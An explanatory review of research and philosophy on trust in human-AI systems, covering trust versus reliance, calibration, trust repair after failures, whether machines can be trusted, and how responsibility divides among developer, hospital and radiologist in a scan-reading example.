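# Trust in systems that combine people and AI: who or what is trusted, and how trust is repaired after failure

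## What do trust and reliance mean when people work with machines?

Psychologists, philosophers, engineers and computer scientists study when people let software shape their decisions, whether they are right to, and what they do after the software gets something badly wrong. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces this research to the 1980s, when professionals began to take advice from computerised decision aids and early studies found them accepting advice that was plainly wrong. The field still has no agreed definition of trust, partly because several parties are involved in any decision that people make with a machine, and "I trust it" can refer to any of them.

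Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads chest scans and marks the ones likely to show a tumour. A radiologist looks at each scan with the tool's answer beside it and writes a report. A patient gets a letter saying there is no sign of a tumour.

That letter involves five parties. The *tool* is the software, and the *developer* is the company that built it. The *deployer* is the institution that puts the tool into use, in this case the hospital (elsewhere it might be an airline or a tax office). The *operator* is the radiologist, who works with the tool and passes on or acts on its output. The *affected person* is the patient. The result concerns him, but he never touches the software and may not know it exists.

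If he believes the letter, he is probably trusting the hospital, or the radiologist if he has met her. But the radiologist is in a different position, because she watches the tool work every day and has never met anyone who built it. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, point out that people may neither trust nor distrust an AI system itself, and may instead be thinking of whoever is responsible for it.

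### Trust and reliance

*Reliance*, in the sense used here, is acting on the assumption that something will work. A radiologist relies on the hospital's electricity when she acts as though the lights will work. She has no view about the power supply's motives, because it has none, and if the power fails she is annoyed.

*Trust* involves more than reliance. Someone who trusts another party is willing to be vulnerable to it because he expects it to do what he needs. Suppose the patient learned that the hospital had known for months that the tool missed a certain kind of tumour, and had kept quiet. He would feel betrayed, whereas a power cut would only annoy him.

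Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, report that most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, but disagree about what that is. Candidates include goodwill on the part of the trusted party and self-interest. Philosophers also dispute whether a machine could ever supply this additional element.

### What trust rests on

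Most psychologists who study trust in AI start from a model developed for managers and employees rather than machines, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do a particular thing that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party.

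They distinguish trust from predictability, cooperation and risk-taking. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but no employee trusts that boss with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a manager would punish any double-dealing. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, since there is no other party to be vulnerable to. The definition applies, they say, to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. A scan-reading tool is hard to classify because it seems to have more of a will than the weather but less than a colleague.

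Trust in this model rests on three perceptions. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Any one can be missing when the others are present. Mayer and his co-authors imagine a mentor who knows the company thoroughly and is scrupulously honest but has no particular attachment to a younger employee, who might well hesitate to confess a mistake. A kind mentor without the knowledge could seriously damage the employee's career.

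Because ability is specific to a domain, they think the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". The radiologist may trust the tool to find lung tumours but have no grounds for trusting it to find a cracked rib.

Two other parts of the model matter after a failure. First, people differ in how readily they trust before they have any evidence, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. Second, trust is only a willingness to take a risk. A person compares their trust with the risk in the situation, acts if the trust is greater, and then revises the three perceptions based on the outcome. A bad outcome might lower any of the three, depending on how the person explains what went wrong.

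Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, carried the idea over to machines. They had accidents in view. Pilots left the autopilot in charge while it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice a navigation fault for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They also had the opposite case, of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Their definition makes no mention of a will. Trust is the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, and the agent may be a person or a piece of automation. They match the three bases of trust in people with three bases of trust in automation:

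| Trust in a person | Trust in automation | What the radiologist might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | How often is the tool right on scans like these? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its method suits the situation | Does it respond to the lung, or to a mark that one scanner leaves on its images? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers made it, and whether this use is one they intended | Did the developer build it for healthy people at a routine check, or for patients with symptoms? |

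The match gets looser towards the bottom. Performance is roughly the same as ability. But the tool has no wish to do the radiologist good, and when she asks about its purpose, she learns about its designers. An account of trust in the machine therefore already includes its developer. This matters because Lee and See expect trust that rests on several bases to survive shocks better than trust that rests on one. Research on close relationships suggested to them that trust based on understanding motives holds up better than trust based only on a record of good performance.

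### Deserving trust, trusting, and acting on it

Lee and See call trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and they list factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, such as workload, shortage of time and the operator's confidence in her own skill. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), makes further distinctions. *Trustworthiness* is whatever makes a party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The radiologist has an impression, possibly mistaken, of the tool's trustworthiness. That impression leads to an attitude, her willingness to rely on the tool, and the attitude may lead to behaviour, such as signing a report that agrees with the tool.

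In the standard model each of these leads to the next, but Everett and colleagues collect cases where this does not happen. People often report that they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because the stakes seem high or the technology makes them anxious. Conversely, participants in one cross-cultural study reported less trust in AI advisers than in human ones on moral questions, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

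This is why two studies of the same tool can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the hospital halves the time allowed for each scan. One team of researchers asks the radiologists how far they trust the tool and gets low scores. Another counts how often the radiologists' reports agree with the tool and gets a very high figure. That figure reflects time pressure as well as trust, and trust may account for little of it.

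In research on AI assistants for programmers, Baltes and colleagues object that some articles equate trust with how often programmers accept the generated code. Some of this work has co-authors employed by companies that sell such tools. Many programmers use these assistants even though they distrust their accuracy. Duenser and Douglas note that a person might use a system they distrust because their job requires it.

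Trust questionnaires can also blur who or what is being trusted. The scales that Everett and colleagues compare have from 3 to 40 questions, and some ask only about performance. A widely used 12-item scale combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score. Another scale includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy", and a third asks whether people feel assured because a reputable institution made the system. A high total on either of the last two could come from confidence in the company as easily as from confidence in the software, so it is worth checking the wording of the questions before comparing results.

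### The right amount of trust

*Calibration* is the match between how much people trust or rely on a system and how well it performs. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities *overtrust*, which leads people to misuse the system. Trust that falls short of those capabilities is *undertrust* (Lee and See call it "distrust"), which leads people not to use a system that would help them.

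Suppose the tool is right on 90 scans out of 100, and the radiologist, reading alone, is right on 80. If she follows the tool on every scan, 90 of her reports will be right. If she follows it on half of them, chosen without knowing where it goes wrong, and reads the other half unaided, she gets 45 right from the tool and 40 from her own reading, for a total of 85. Because of undertrust, five more patients receive an incorrect report.

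More generally, if she follows the tool on a share *f* of the scans, she can expect 90*f* + 80(1 − *f*) correct reports, which increases with *f*. She therefore does best by always following it, which gives her 90 correct reports on average. Following it 90% of the time, to match its accuracy, would give her 89.

The radiologist who always follows the tool is not necessarily well calibrated. Following it is the best she can do as long as she cannot tell its errors from its successes. But if she follows it because she thinks it never errs, she overtrusts it, and she will fail to look twice when a blurred image should make her do so. Always following the tool would also be overtrust for a specialist who is right on 95 scans without it, because she would get five fewer reports right.

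To get more than 90 scans right, a radiologist needs some idea which ten the tool got wrong. Lee and See use the term *specificity* for how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole. A radiologist whose trust is specific might accept the tool's answers on large tumours and check its answers on small ones near the heart.

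Researchers measure calibration in different ways. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found many definitions of "appropriate" trust and its near-synonyms. Several compare what a person believes about the system with what it can do. Another counts the share of tasks on which people used the tool's correct answers and did not use its incorrect ones.

By that measure, the radiologist who follows every answer scores 90%, and the one who follows half of them scores 50%, because she used 45 right answers and did not use 5 wrong ones. Yet 85% of her reports were right. Her score would match the accuracy of her reports only if "using" the tool's answer meant giving the same yes or no, however she reached it. Readers can therefore learn little from a ten-point rise in "appropriate trust" unless the experimenter also explains what counted as using an answer.

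### Two kinds of failure, and two aims afterwards

A tool that reads medical scans will eventually miss a tumour, and how people react will depend on what they think the miss reveals. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes trust in a person's competence, meaning the skills a job requires, from trust in their integrity. A *competence failure* shows a lack of ability or reliability, as when the tool overlooks a tumour on a scan. An *integrity failure* shows dishonesty or disregard for obligations. The same missed tumour could be an integrity failure if the developer knew that the tool did badly on images from older scanners and sold it to a hospital full of them without saying so.

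Researchers now also apply this pair to machines. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) sorts a robot's violations into failing to perform as expected and breaking rules or promises, and *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) uses the same division for chatbots. Benevolence is no longer a separate category. A hospital's indifference to its patients would have to count as a failure of integrity, which seems acceptable but blurs a distinction that Mayer and his co-authors drew on purpose.

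People judge failures of skill and failures of honesty differently, and Kim and colleagues explain why using earlier work in psychology. People assume that a skilled worker can have a bad day but an unskilled one cannot produce brilliant work, so they conclude little from a single poor performance. They also assume that dishonest people often behave well when it pays or when someone is watching, but that honest people never steal, so they treat a single theft as proof of dishonesty. These assumptions are about people, and a radiologist may be less willing to excuse a poor performance by software.

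Kim and colleagues use *trust repair* to mean activities that aim to make a person's beliefs and intentions towards the other party more positive after a violation. *Recalibration* aims for the level of trust that performance justifies, which may be lower than the present level. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (2023), de Visser, Momen and colleagues propose a scheme in which repair raises trust that is too low (undertrust), while "dampening" people's expectations lowers trust that is too high (overtrust). *How Much Trust is Enough* (2026) makes the related argument that designers should stop trying only to increase trust.

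*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses "recalibration" more loosely, to mean the difference in reported trust between people who encountered an error and people who did not. This difference shows that trust changed, but not whether it ended up closer to the level it should be.

In the hospital example, suppose the radiologist believed that the tool was right on 99 scans in 100, and the missed tumour lowers her estimate to 70. The true figure is 90 throughout. If the developer's apology brings her estimate back to 99, it has fully repaired her trust, but she overtrusts the tool as much as she did before the miss. If the miss had lowered her estimate only to 90, her trust would have matched the tool's accuracy and needed no repair.

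## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose the scan-reading tool misses a tumour, and the patient gets a letter giving him the all-clear. When he learns of the mistake, he may say that he had trusted the hospital, the radiologist or "the computer". Many philosophers would object only to the last of these, because they think that people can trust only what could betray them, and that a machine can fail the patient but cannot betray him.

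The distinction between trust and mere reliance goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The stock example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours in Königsberg supposedly relied on his daily walk to tell the time. If he had stayed home one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he had promised them nothing, so they had no complaint against him. If he had promised to knock on a neighbour's window at noon and then not bothered, the neighbour could reasonably have felt betrayed.

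The philosophers who followed Baier, as C. Thi Nguyen recounts in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), mostly gave up her emphasis on goodwill. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. Karen Jones thinks a trustworthy person treats the fact that somebody is counting on her as a reason to act. For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone means believing she has made a commitment and relying on her to keep it. But they kept Baier's test, that trust is present where betrayal is possible, and the assumption that only a party with motives or commitments of its own can betray anyone.

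### Ryan's case against trusting AI

Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), uses this tradition to criticise the European Commission's expert group on AI. The group's 2019 guidelines called for trustworthy AI, and applied the word to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations around it. Ryan has no objection to trusting the people and organisations, but he argues that nobody can trust the technology and that it therefore cannot be trustworthy.

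He starts with a general form, in which A trusts B to do X, and collects the conditions that philosophers have proposed:

1. A is confident that B will do X.
2. A believes that B is competent to do X.
3. A is vulnerable to what B does.
4. A may feel betrayed if B does not do X.
5. A has some view about B's motive for doing X.

Philosophers disagree most about the motive of the trusted party, and Ryan sorts their views into three accounts of what it means for A to trust B to do X. On the *rational* account, trusting B is only predicting that B will do X. B's motive does not matter, and the account leaves out betrayal. On the *affective* account, A expects B to act out of goodwill towards A. On the *normative* account, A expects B to do X because B has a commitment to A and so ought to do it.

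Ryan grants that AI can meet the confidence, competence and vulnerability conditions for trust. People who fear AI now may become confident in it, as they did with trains and telephones. Competence is an engineering problem, and engineers have largely solved it for chess. People are vulnerable to AI, including those who never chose to use it, such as patients.

Ryan thinks the comparison with people fails when it comes to betrayal. When a computer will not start, a lift is out of order or a dog left alone tears up the sofa, the owner may be disappointed but would be wrong to feel betrayed. Ryan also discusses a harder case from philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani has to rush his wife to hospital and orders Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, then resists when Tavani tries to take the controls. Tavani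 would feel let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

Ryan then tests AI against each of the three accounts of motive. AI passes the rational test, but he denies that this is a test of trust. His example, from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and may call him reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy. The rational account implies that they can trust him. Ryan adds, following O'Neill, that prediction alone would not explain why people sometimes place trust where the record is poor, as when they sign a peace treaty with a party that has broken its word before.

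On the affective account, the trusted party has to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Developers might program a system to imitate concern, but Ryan holds that it feels nothing, so none of its decisions matter to it. On the normative account, the trusted party has to understand what others expect of it and be free to refuse when the request is wrong. For example, a man who has promised to keep a friend's secret may break that promise if the friend has a politician locked in the basement. The trusted party must also be a suitable target for blame if it fails. Ryan thinks that AI is not, even when its behaviour surprises its developers, who remain responsible for releasing it.

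On Ryan's view, then, the hospital's tool could disappoint the patient but not breach their trust. He would attribute any breach to the developer or the people using the tool, who failed to set up procedures that would have prevented the miss. He wants to replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", partly because he fears that companies will use the software to avoid responsibility.

If O'Neill is right that a patient can trust a doctor without expecting goodwill, then a tool's lack of goodwill does not rule out trusting it. Ryan's argument therefore depends mostly on responsibility, where it is stronger, since even philosophers who defend trust in AI mostly agree that blaming software is pointless. His dismissal of the rational account is weaker because it assumes that the possibility of betrayal is what distinguishes trust. Lee and See, whose definition leaves out the other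 party's will, could accept everything Ryan says about machines and still say that the radiologist trusts her tool.

Ryan also restricted the argument to narrow AI, systems built for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. A scan reader is narrow, but a chatbot that gives medical advice, writes software and keeps people company is much less so. The argument extends to the chatbot only if it also lacks feeling and responsibility, and its range of abilities does not show whether it does.

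### Trusting a rope

Nguyen argues that people can trust things that have no mind. Climbers say they trust a rope, and they react with something much sharper than disappointment when it fails. Trust in this sense is what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude, which means relying on something without stopping to ask whether it will fail. He thinks people need this attitude because they cannot check everything they depend on.

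People can rely on something without trusting it. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground to hold her weight, but she tests every step because she does not trust it. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. Nguyen quotes a manual for trail runners that warns them not to trust stiles and wooden bridges. Runners have to step on these anyway, so the warning is about doing it with care. Trust in this sense is a disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees and can survive a moment of doubt.

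People say that their shaking hands or failing memory betrayed them without accusing either of malice. Nguyen argues that trusting a thing means letting it into one's own thinking and acting, so its failure feels like the failure of a part of oneself. He does not claim that a rope that fails deserves moral criticism. He thinks there are at least two kinds of trust, both of which extend what a person can do, and he does not want to replace the accounts of trust between people.

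Nguyen gives two answers to the objection that the climber really trusts the manufacturer, not the rope. First, the makers of some systems, including machine-learning systems, can no longer understand them, so trust in the makers does not fully account for trust in the system. Second, a climber wondering about an old rope wants to know whether it is still good after years of use, not what the manufacturer intended.

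If the radiologist has stopped wondering whether her tool works, she trusts it in this sense, and when it misses the tumour she might feel as she would if her own eyes had failed her. The patient doesn't trust the tool in this way, because he never used it. If he accepted anything without question, it was the letter. So even the most generous account of trust in objects gives him no grounds for saying that the tool betrayed him, though it may give the radiologist some.

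On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him as soon as they stopped thinking about his walk, yet philosophers have used this case as an example of reliance without trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's account, on which the simplest kind of trust is reliance without monitoring, runs into a similar difficulty. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, ask why reliance should need constant checking at all. People rely on many things they never check, and it is unclear what calling that trust adds.

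### Trusting a system to do a stated thing

In computer science, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adapts Hawley's idea of commitment into a *contract*, meaning any explicit or implicit statement of what a system will do. In this account, a person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to its actions. If the person sees no risk, the question of trust does not arise. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can in fact keep it, so a system might be trustworthy for accuracy but not for privacy.

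A contract can cover accuracy on particular cases rather than overall accuracy. Suppose a tool is right on nine in ten scans from one scanner and one in ten from another, and it reads equal numbers from each, so it is right half the time overall. A radiologist who does not know the pattern should ignore the tool, but one who does can use it on scans from the first scanner. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

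On one definition, trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The proposed test is to measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. A radiologist who trusts a tool because she has compared its answers with biopsies would trust it less as it got worse, but a colleague who trusts it because the screen looks expensive would not. The colleague's trust would be unwarranted even if it matched the tool's accuracy exactly, because it doesn't depend on that accuracy.

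Whether the missed tumour broke a contract depends on the contract's terms. If the tool was supposed to be right on 90 scans in 100, one miss does not break the contract. If it was supposed to mark every tumour above a certain size, and this one was larger than that, the miss does break it. This distinction is useful but may not comfort the patient. Durán and Pozzi raise the same worry about judging a system by its overall record. By that standard, a tool that wrongly classifies one cancer patient as healthy still counts as reliable, but it is not obvious that doctors are entitled to carry on as before.

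The definition is also hard to reconcile with Ryan's objection. Jacovi and colleagues prefer "trust" to "reliance" because people attribute intentions to AI but not to a stool, yet they also say that AI has no real intentions. So the trust they describe depends on a mistake by the user, which is what Ryan calls misplaced trust. Their contract is also not a promise by the machine, because the developer is obliged to keep it. They treat a user's trust in the developer as indirect trust between people and leave it out of their model.

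### What the word "distrust" is for

If people mostly agree on the facts about machines, the remaining dispute may be over which concept of trust to use. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks which concept it would be best for people to have, and compares accounts that require a mind with those that do not. A good concept should separate trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of how they feel when trust fails, and leave room for distrust.

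Feelings support Baier's side less clearly than one might expect. Viehoff notes that when a student he trusted to attend an online office hour does not turn up, he is slightly annoyed, and "betrayed" would be far too strong. So trust between people does not always bring the possibility of full-blown betrayal. In Viehoff's view, the cases share the sudden reversal of an expectation, which a violinist whose bow fails in the middle of a concert also feels. But the radiologist would feel it in a power cut too, so to be consistent, Viehoff would have to say that she had trusted the electricity, as Nguyen presumably would.

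Viehoff finds no concept clearly better than the others as long as everybody knows which one they are using. In practice people mix them. Critics such as Ryan worry that people who call a machine trustworthy will expect the goodwill that the word implies between people, and will excuse the company when things go wrong. Viehoff answers that people could learn a thinner concept instead, and cites evidence that people who assess AI agents for trustworthiness are no more likely to hold the agents fully responsible.

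Viehoff's more original argument concerns distrust. Anyone who says that machines are not the kind of thing to trust must also say that they are not the kind of thing to distrust, which leaves only the choice of whether to rely on them. For many people, an employer or a public office has already made that choice. Viehoff thinks that when large companies impose a technology that is hard to understand, people benefit from being able to distrust it, with the vigilance and anger that distrust brings. Designers might also respond to the distrust. If philosophers succeeded in restricting the word in this way, a company could dismiss a customer's complaint as a category mistake.

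Under Ryan's rule, the radiologist could still call the tool unreliable, check every answer, warn her colleagues and distrust the developer. She could not direct resentment at the tool, but Ryan would say that it was never the right target. Viehoff admits that which usage works out better is partly an empirical question and hard to predict. In any case, the argument gives a practical reason for keeping the word but does not show that a machine can owe anybody anything.

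Viehoff has some sympathy for a compromise by Philip Nickel, in which a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool when she gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to do what it ought to do, given its function. If the tool fails, its designers are to blame. But Viehoff notices, as do Durán and Pozzi, that this compromise is unstable, because if the designers are to blame, the doctor seems to have been trusting them all along.

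### What people say

Ordinary speakers do not seem to share the philosophers' reservations about saying that we trust machines. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a natural sentence, but not sentences about trusting the moon or the number five. They take this as evidence that people treat AI as a social agent, but say it is a separate question whether AI can really take part in a relationship of trust.

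They are right to keep the questions apart. The finding concerns what people are willing to say, and people can treat a thing as having intentions when it has none. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes users who know that an assistant is not a full moral agent and still experience the relationship as one of trust. If trust requires goodwill or responsibility in the trusted party, their experience would not give the assistant either one.

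The sentence "I trust the AI" is also ambiguous. *Keep Trusting* points out that "trust" and "rely on" are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, and that people can sensibly say they trust a bathroom scale. Participants who accepted the sentence may have meant only that the AI usually works. The moon example counts somewhat against this reading, since the moon is extremely dependable, but hardly anyone depends on the moon for a task, and the number five does nothing at all. A rope or a scale would be a better comparison, because Nguyen predicts that people will speak of trusting those too.

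People also differ in whether they mention machines when they describe trust. In *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of concepts of trust among Africans, respondents briefly described what trust meant to them. Some wrote about trusting a "human or machine", while others mentioned only people.

Usage matters more to Viehoff's question than to Ryan's, because a rule against applying a concept to chatbots is a poor one if nobody can stop doing it. But even here usage has a limit, since the philosopher Alberto Giubilini sets a condition on definitions. A definition that lets people trust AI must also fit how they speak of trusting one another. Otherwise it has changed the meaning of the word and is no longer about trust.

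### Giving up the extra ingredient

Durán and Pozzi's survey of the debate shows little agreement between the two sides. Some defenders of trust in AI attribute a minimal kind of agency to it. Georg Starke and colleagues compare it to the Berlin key, which can't be taken out of the lock until the door is locked and so helps get people to lock up. Durán and Pozzi doubt that agency this thin could support the expectations that come with trust, since people don't hold a key accountable. Other defenders, such as Margit Sutrop, say that only the people and institutions behind the system can really be trusted. The defenders agree only that the system must be reliable.

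Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that it was a mistake to look for an extra ingredient that separates trust from reliance. Every candidate has counterexamples, even between people. A small child trusts a parent without any rational assessment, which is a problem for the rational account. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her, which is a problem for Baier's account. So Ferrario treats trust as a measurable property of reliance, present to some degree whenever anyone relies on anything. It rises as people put less effort into monitoring and become more confident that the system will succeed.

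In one example, a lung specialist called Bob uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, so his reliance is appropriate. But he keeps going back to the documentation, interrupts his colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with much less effort. They trust the system more than Bob does, though they rely on it just as appropriately. Bob's hospital may require certain checks whatever he thinks, but his trust can still grow if his confidence does.

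Researchers can work with a quantity like this if they measure confidence as well as checking, since a hurried radiologist checks less whatever she thinks of the tool. But the quantity has no connection with betrayal. If the developer had concealed a known fault, the patient would have a grievance that he would not have over an honest miss, yet the radiologist's level of trust in the tool might be the same in both cases. Ferrario allows that ethics and motives help to explain how and why people trust, but leaves them out of the definition. Researchers who adopt that definition would need a separate account of betrayal.

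## Who answers for an AI system: its developer, the institution that deploys it or the person operating it?

If the developer hid a fault in the scan-reading tool, the patient's complaint is against the developer, whatever philosophers decide about trusting software. But the hospital chose the tool and decided how many scans a radiologist has to read in an hour, and the radiologist signed the report, so the patient might reasonably want an answer from any of the three.

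### Trust that reaches people through the software

Jacovi and colleagues use the term "interpersonal trust by proxy" for trusting a tool because one trusts the company that made it. They cite research linking discriminatory workplaces to discriminatory AI tools, and infer that people who suffer discrimination have more reason to trust a tool if the team behind it represents them. Someone who reasons this way may know nothing about the tool's accuracy, but she expects its makers' aims to affect what it can do.

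Their test for warranted trust is to make the tool worse and see whether trust falls. This test does not work for the tool's makers. They think a tool's capabilities are well defined, whereas a person who is able and willing to keep a promise can still fail to keep it because he caught a cold. Biopsy results can show a radiologist how often the tool is right, but not whether the company would tell her if it discovered a fault.

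Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, put the institution at the centre. They reject both the view that only full moral agents can be trustworthy and the view that reliability is enough. They propose to treat an AI system as something complex and distributed, with an institution around it, and to judge it much as one would judge an institution. Such a system is trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

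1. It is competent at its task.
2. It is responsive to the morally important facts of the setting.
3. It comes with public evidence of both.

They apply this only to systems that help somebody decide whether a person qualifies for some good or bad treatment. Choosing which patients to call back for a biopsy seems to count. Competence would mean accuracy on this hospital's patients and scanners. Responsiveness would mean, among other things, that somebody had noticed that a missed tumour harms a patient far more than an unnecessary second scan does, and had set the tool to mark doubtful cases. Public evidence might be a yearly count of missed tumours.

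The second condition partly serves the purpose that goodwill serves between people, and an institution can meet it through its rules and staff without having feelings. The third is harder to accept as part of trustworthiness. A secretive hospital with an excellent record would fail it, even though its patients are well cared for. The condition seems to concern whether people have good grounds to trust the hospital more than whether the hospital deserves trust. Purves and colleagues could answer that an institution with this much power over people owes them the evidence, so secrecy is itself a failing.

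Other philosophers argue that trust in AI involves a wider range of people and institutions. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, argue that anyone who trusts an artefact is trusting its designers, who belong to a network of producers and regulators. Like Ryan, they worry that treating AI as a person lets the people behind it avoid responsibility. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, extend the network to politicians, the media and universities, because these shape what the public believes about AI. They conclude that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must first restore public trust in democratic institutions.

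The network approach of Caltagirone and colleagues might explain why a patient who distrusts the government also distrusts his hospital's software. It is of little help to him after a missed tumour, because the network includes parties he can hardly ask for an explanation, such as a newspaper that praised the tool. Caltagirone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not settle who is legally responsible for an AI system's output.

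### The deployer behind the machine

Most research on trust in robots considers only the user and the robot. *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2024) adds the deployer, meaning whoever the user sees as responsible for the robot. Its main evidence comes from an attempt to run the same study in three places.

Researchers wanted people to guide a robot arm over a set of narrow tubes so that it could pull out bolts with a magnet. At the researchers' own university, people volunteered out of interest, with a chance of winning a £10 voucher, and raised hardly any concerns. At a local manufacturing firm without a union, workers feared that the firm would use poor performance on the task to choose who to make redundant. They agreed to take part, although the task had not changed, after the researchers held workshops with staff, promised that the firm would see only aggregate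 data, and persuaded them that the research team was in charge of the study. At an aerospace firm, management and the union were already in dispute over robots. Workers dismissed every assurance that the researchers were independent, and the study never took place there.

The three cases are weaker evidence than an experiment, because the groups had different jobs and different experience of machines, the researchers changed several things at once at the first firm, and they could measure nothing at the second. Still, a worker who refuses to touch a robot arm because of what his manager might do with the timings distrusts the manager rather than the robot. If the aerospace study had gone ahead, a questionnaire about trust in the robot might have measured workers' opinions of management instead. The workers regarded the firm as the robot's deployer even though the researchers owned and programmed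 it, so the party that people hold responsible may not be the one in control.

Cameron and colleagues also asked eleven people to build LEGO models of robots that provide care. Several imagined a robot they could confide in, and the group agreed that it would be easier to ask a robot than a person to keep a secret. When the researchers asked them to turn their stories round, one participant realised that a manager might get hold of everything the robot had learned.

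The computer security writer Bruce Schneier thinks companies profit when people forget who is behind the machine. In *AI and Trust*, he distinguishes *interpersonal trust*, which is trust in a friend's intentions, from *social trust*, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. Interpersonal trust rests on morals and reputation, while social trust rests mainly on laws and on technology that constrains people, so it can cover millions of strangers. An Uber passenger, for example, knows nothing about her driver's character, but the app tracks them both and each will rate the other.

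Schneier argues that people use the word "trust" for both friends and companies, and so mistake companies for friends. He expects chatbots to make this worse, because they talk like people but are run for a company's benefit. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it is the best one or because the hotel paid the company, and a friendly manner makes the second possibility easy to forget. He therefore wants governments to regulate the organisations that build and control AI, and to impose fiduciary duties on them like those of doctors and lawyers, who must act in their patients' and clients' interests.

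Social trust, as he describes it, is close to what reliance means here, so it does not explain why a patient would feel betrayed by a hospital that hid a fault. The legal duty of loyalty he proposes as a remedy fills that gap. An organisation with this duty owes the patient loyalty and can break that obligation, whether or not anybody there cares about the patient.

### What each party can answer for

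It makes sense for each party to answer for what it controls, and control over an AI system is split along a chain from developer to operator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the people at the user's end know best what they will do with a system but may not know about limits that others found earlier in the chain. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one anonymous expert holds the deployer mainly responsible for matching a system to its use. The expert also wants developers to tell deployers clearly what a system can do, and thinks they currently don't.

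For the hospital, the split looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it can promise | What evidence it can offer | What it can do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, design, testing, stated limits of use | That the tool performs as described on listed kinds of scan, and that the company will report faults it finds | Results on test scans, broken down by scanner and size of tumour | Correct or withdraw the tool, and warn every hospital that has it |
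| Deployer (the hospital) | Choice of tool, staffing, time for each scan, rules for a second reading | A standard of care, whatever software its staff use | Its own record of misses since it bought the tool | Recheck old scans, tell patients, pay compensation, change its procedures |
| Operator (the radiologist) | Her own reading, and whether to follow the tool | Attention and honest judgement on this scan | Her qualifications, her record, her notes | Explain her reading, amend the report, alert the hospital |
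| The tool | Its output, within limits that people set | Nothing on its own account | Logs and past results, for people to interpret | Nothing, until somebody changes it |

Jacovi and colleagues describe different weaknesses in the developer's evidence and the hospital's. A developer can choose test scans to check one particular promise, such as equal accuracy for men and women, but those scans may look quite unlike the ones this hospital takes. Data from the hospital's own use are realistic, but the hospital cannot control which cases turn up and may never learn the right answer for many of them. Experts can also vouch for a tool to people who are unable to judge it, as when a patient accepts the tool because his radiologist does. The question then is whether the expert deserves to be trusted.

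Suppose the missed tumour was on a scan from an old machine. The fault might lie in the training data, if the developer had used hardly any images from similar machines. It might lie in the choice of tool, if the developer had warned about old machines in its documents and the hospital bought the tool anyway. It might lie in staffing, if the developer had recommended a second look at such scans and the hospital had left nobody the time. Or the radiologist might have had the time and the warning, and signed without looking.

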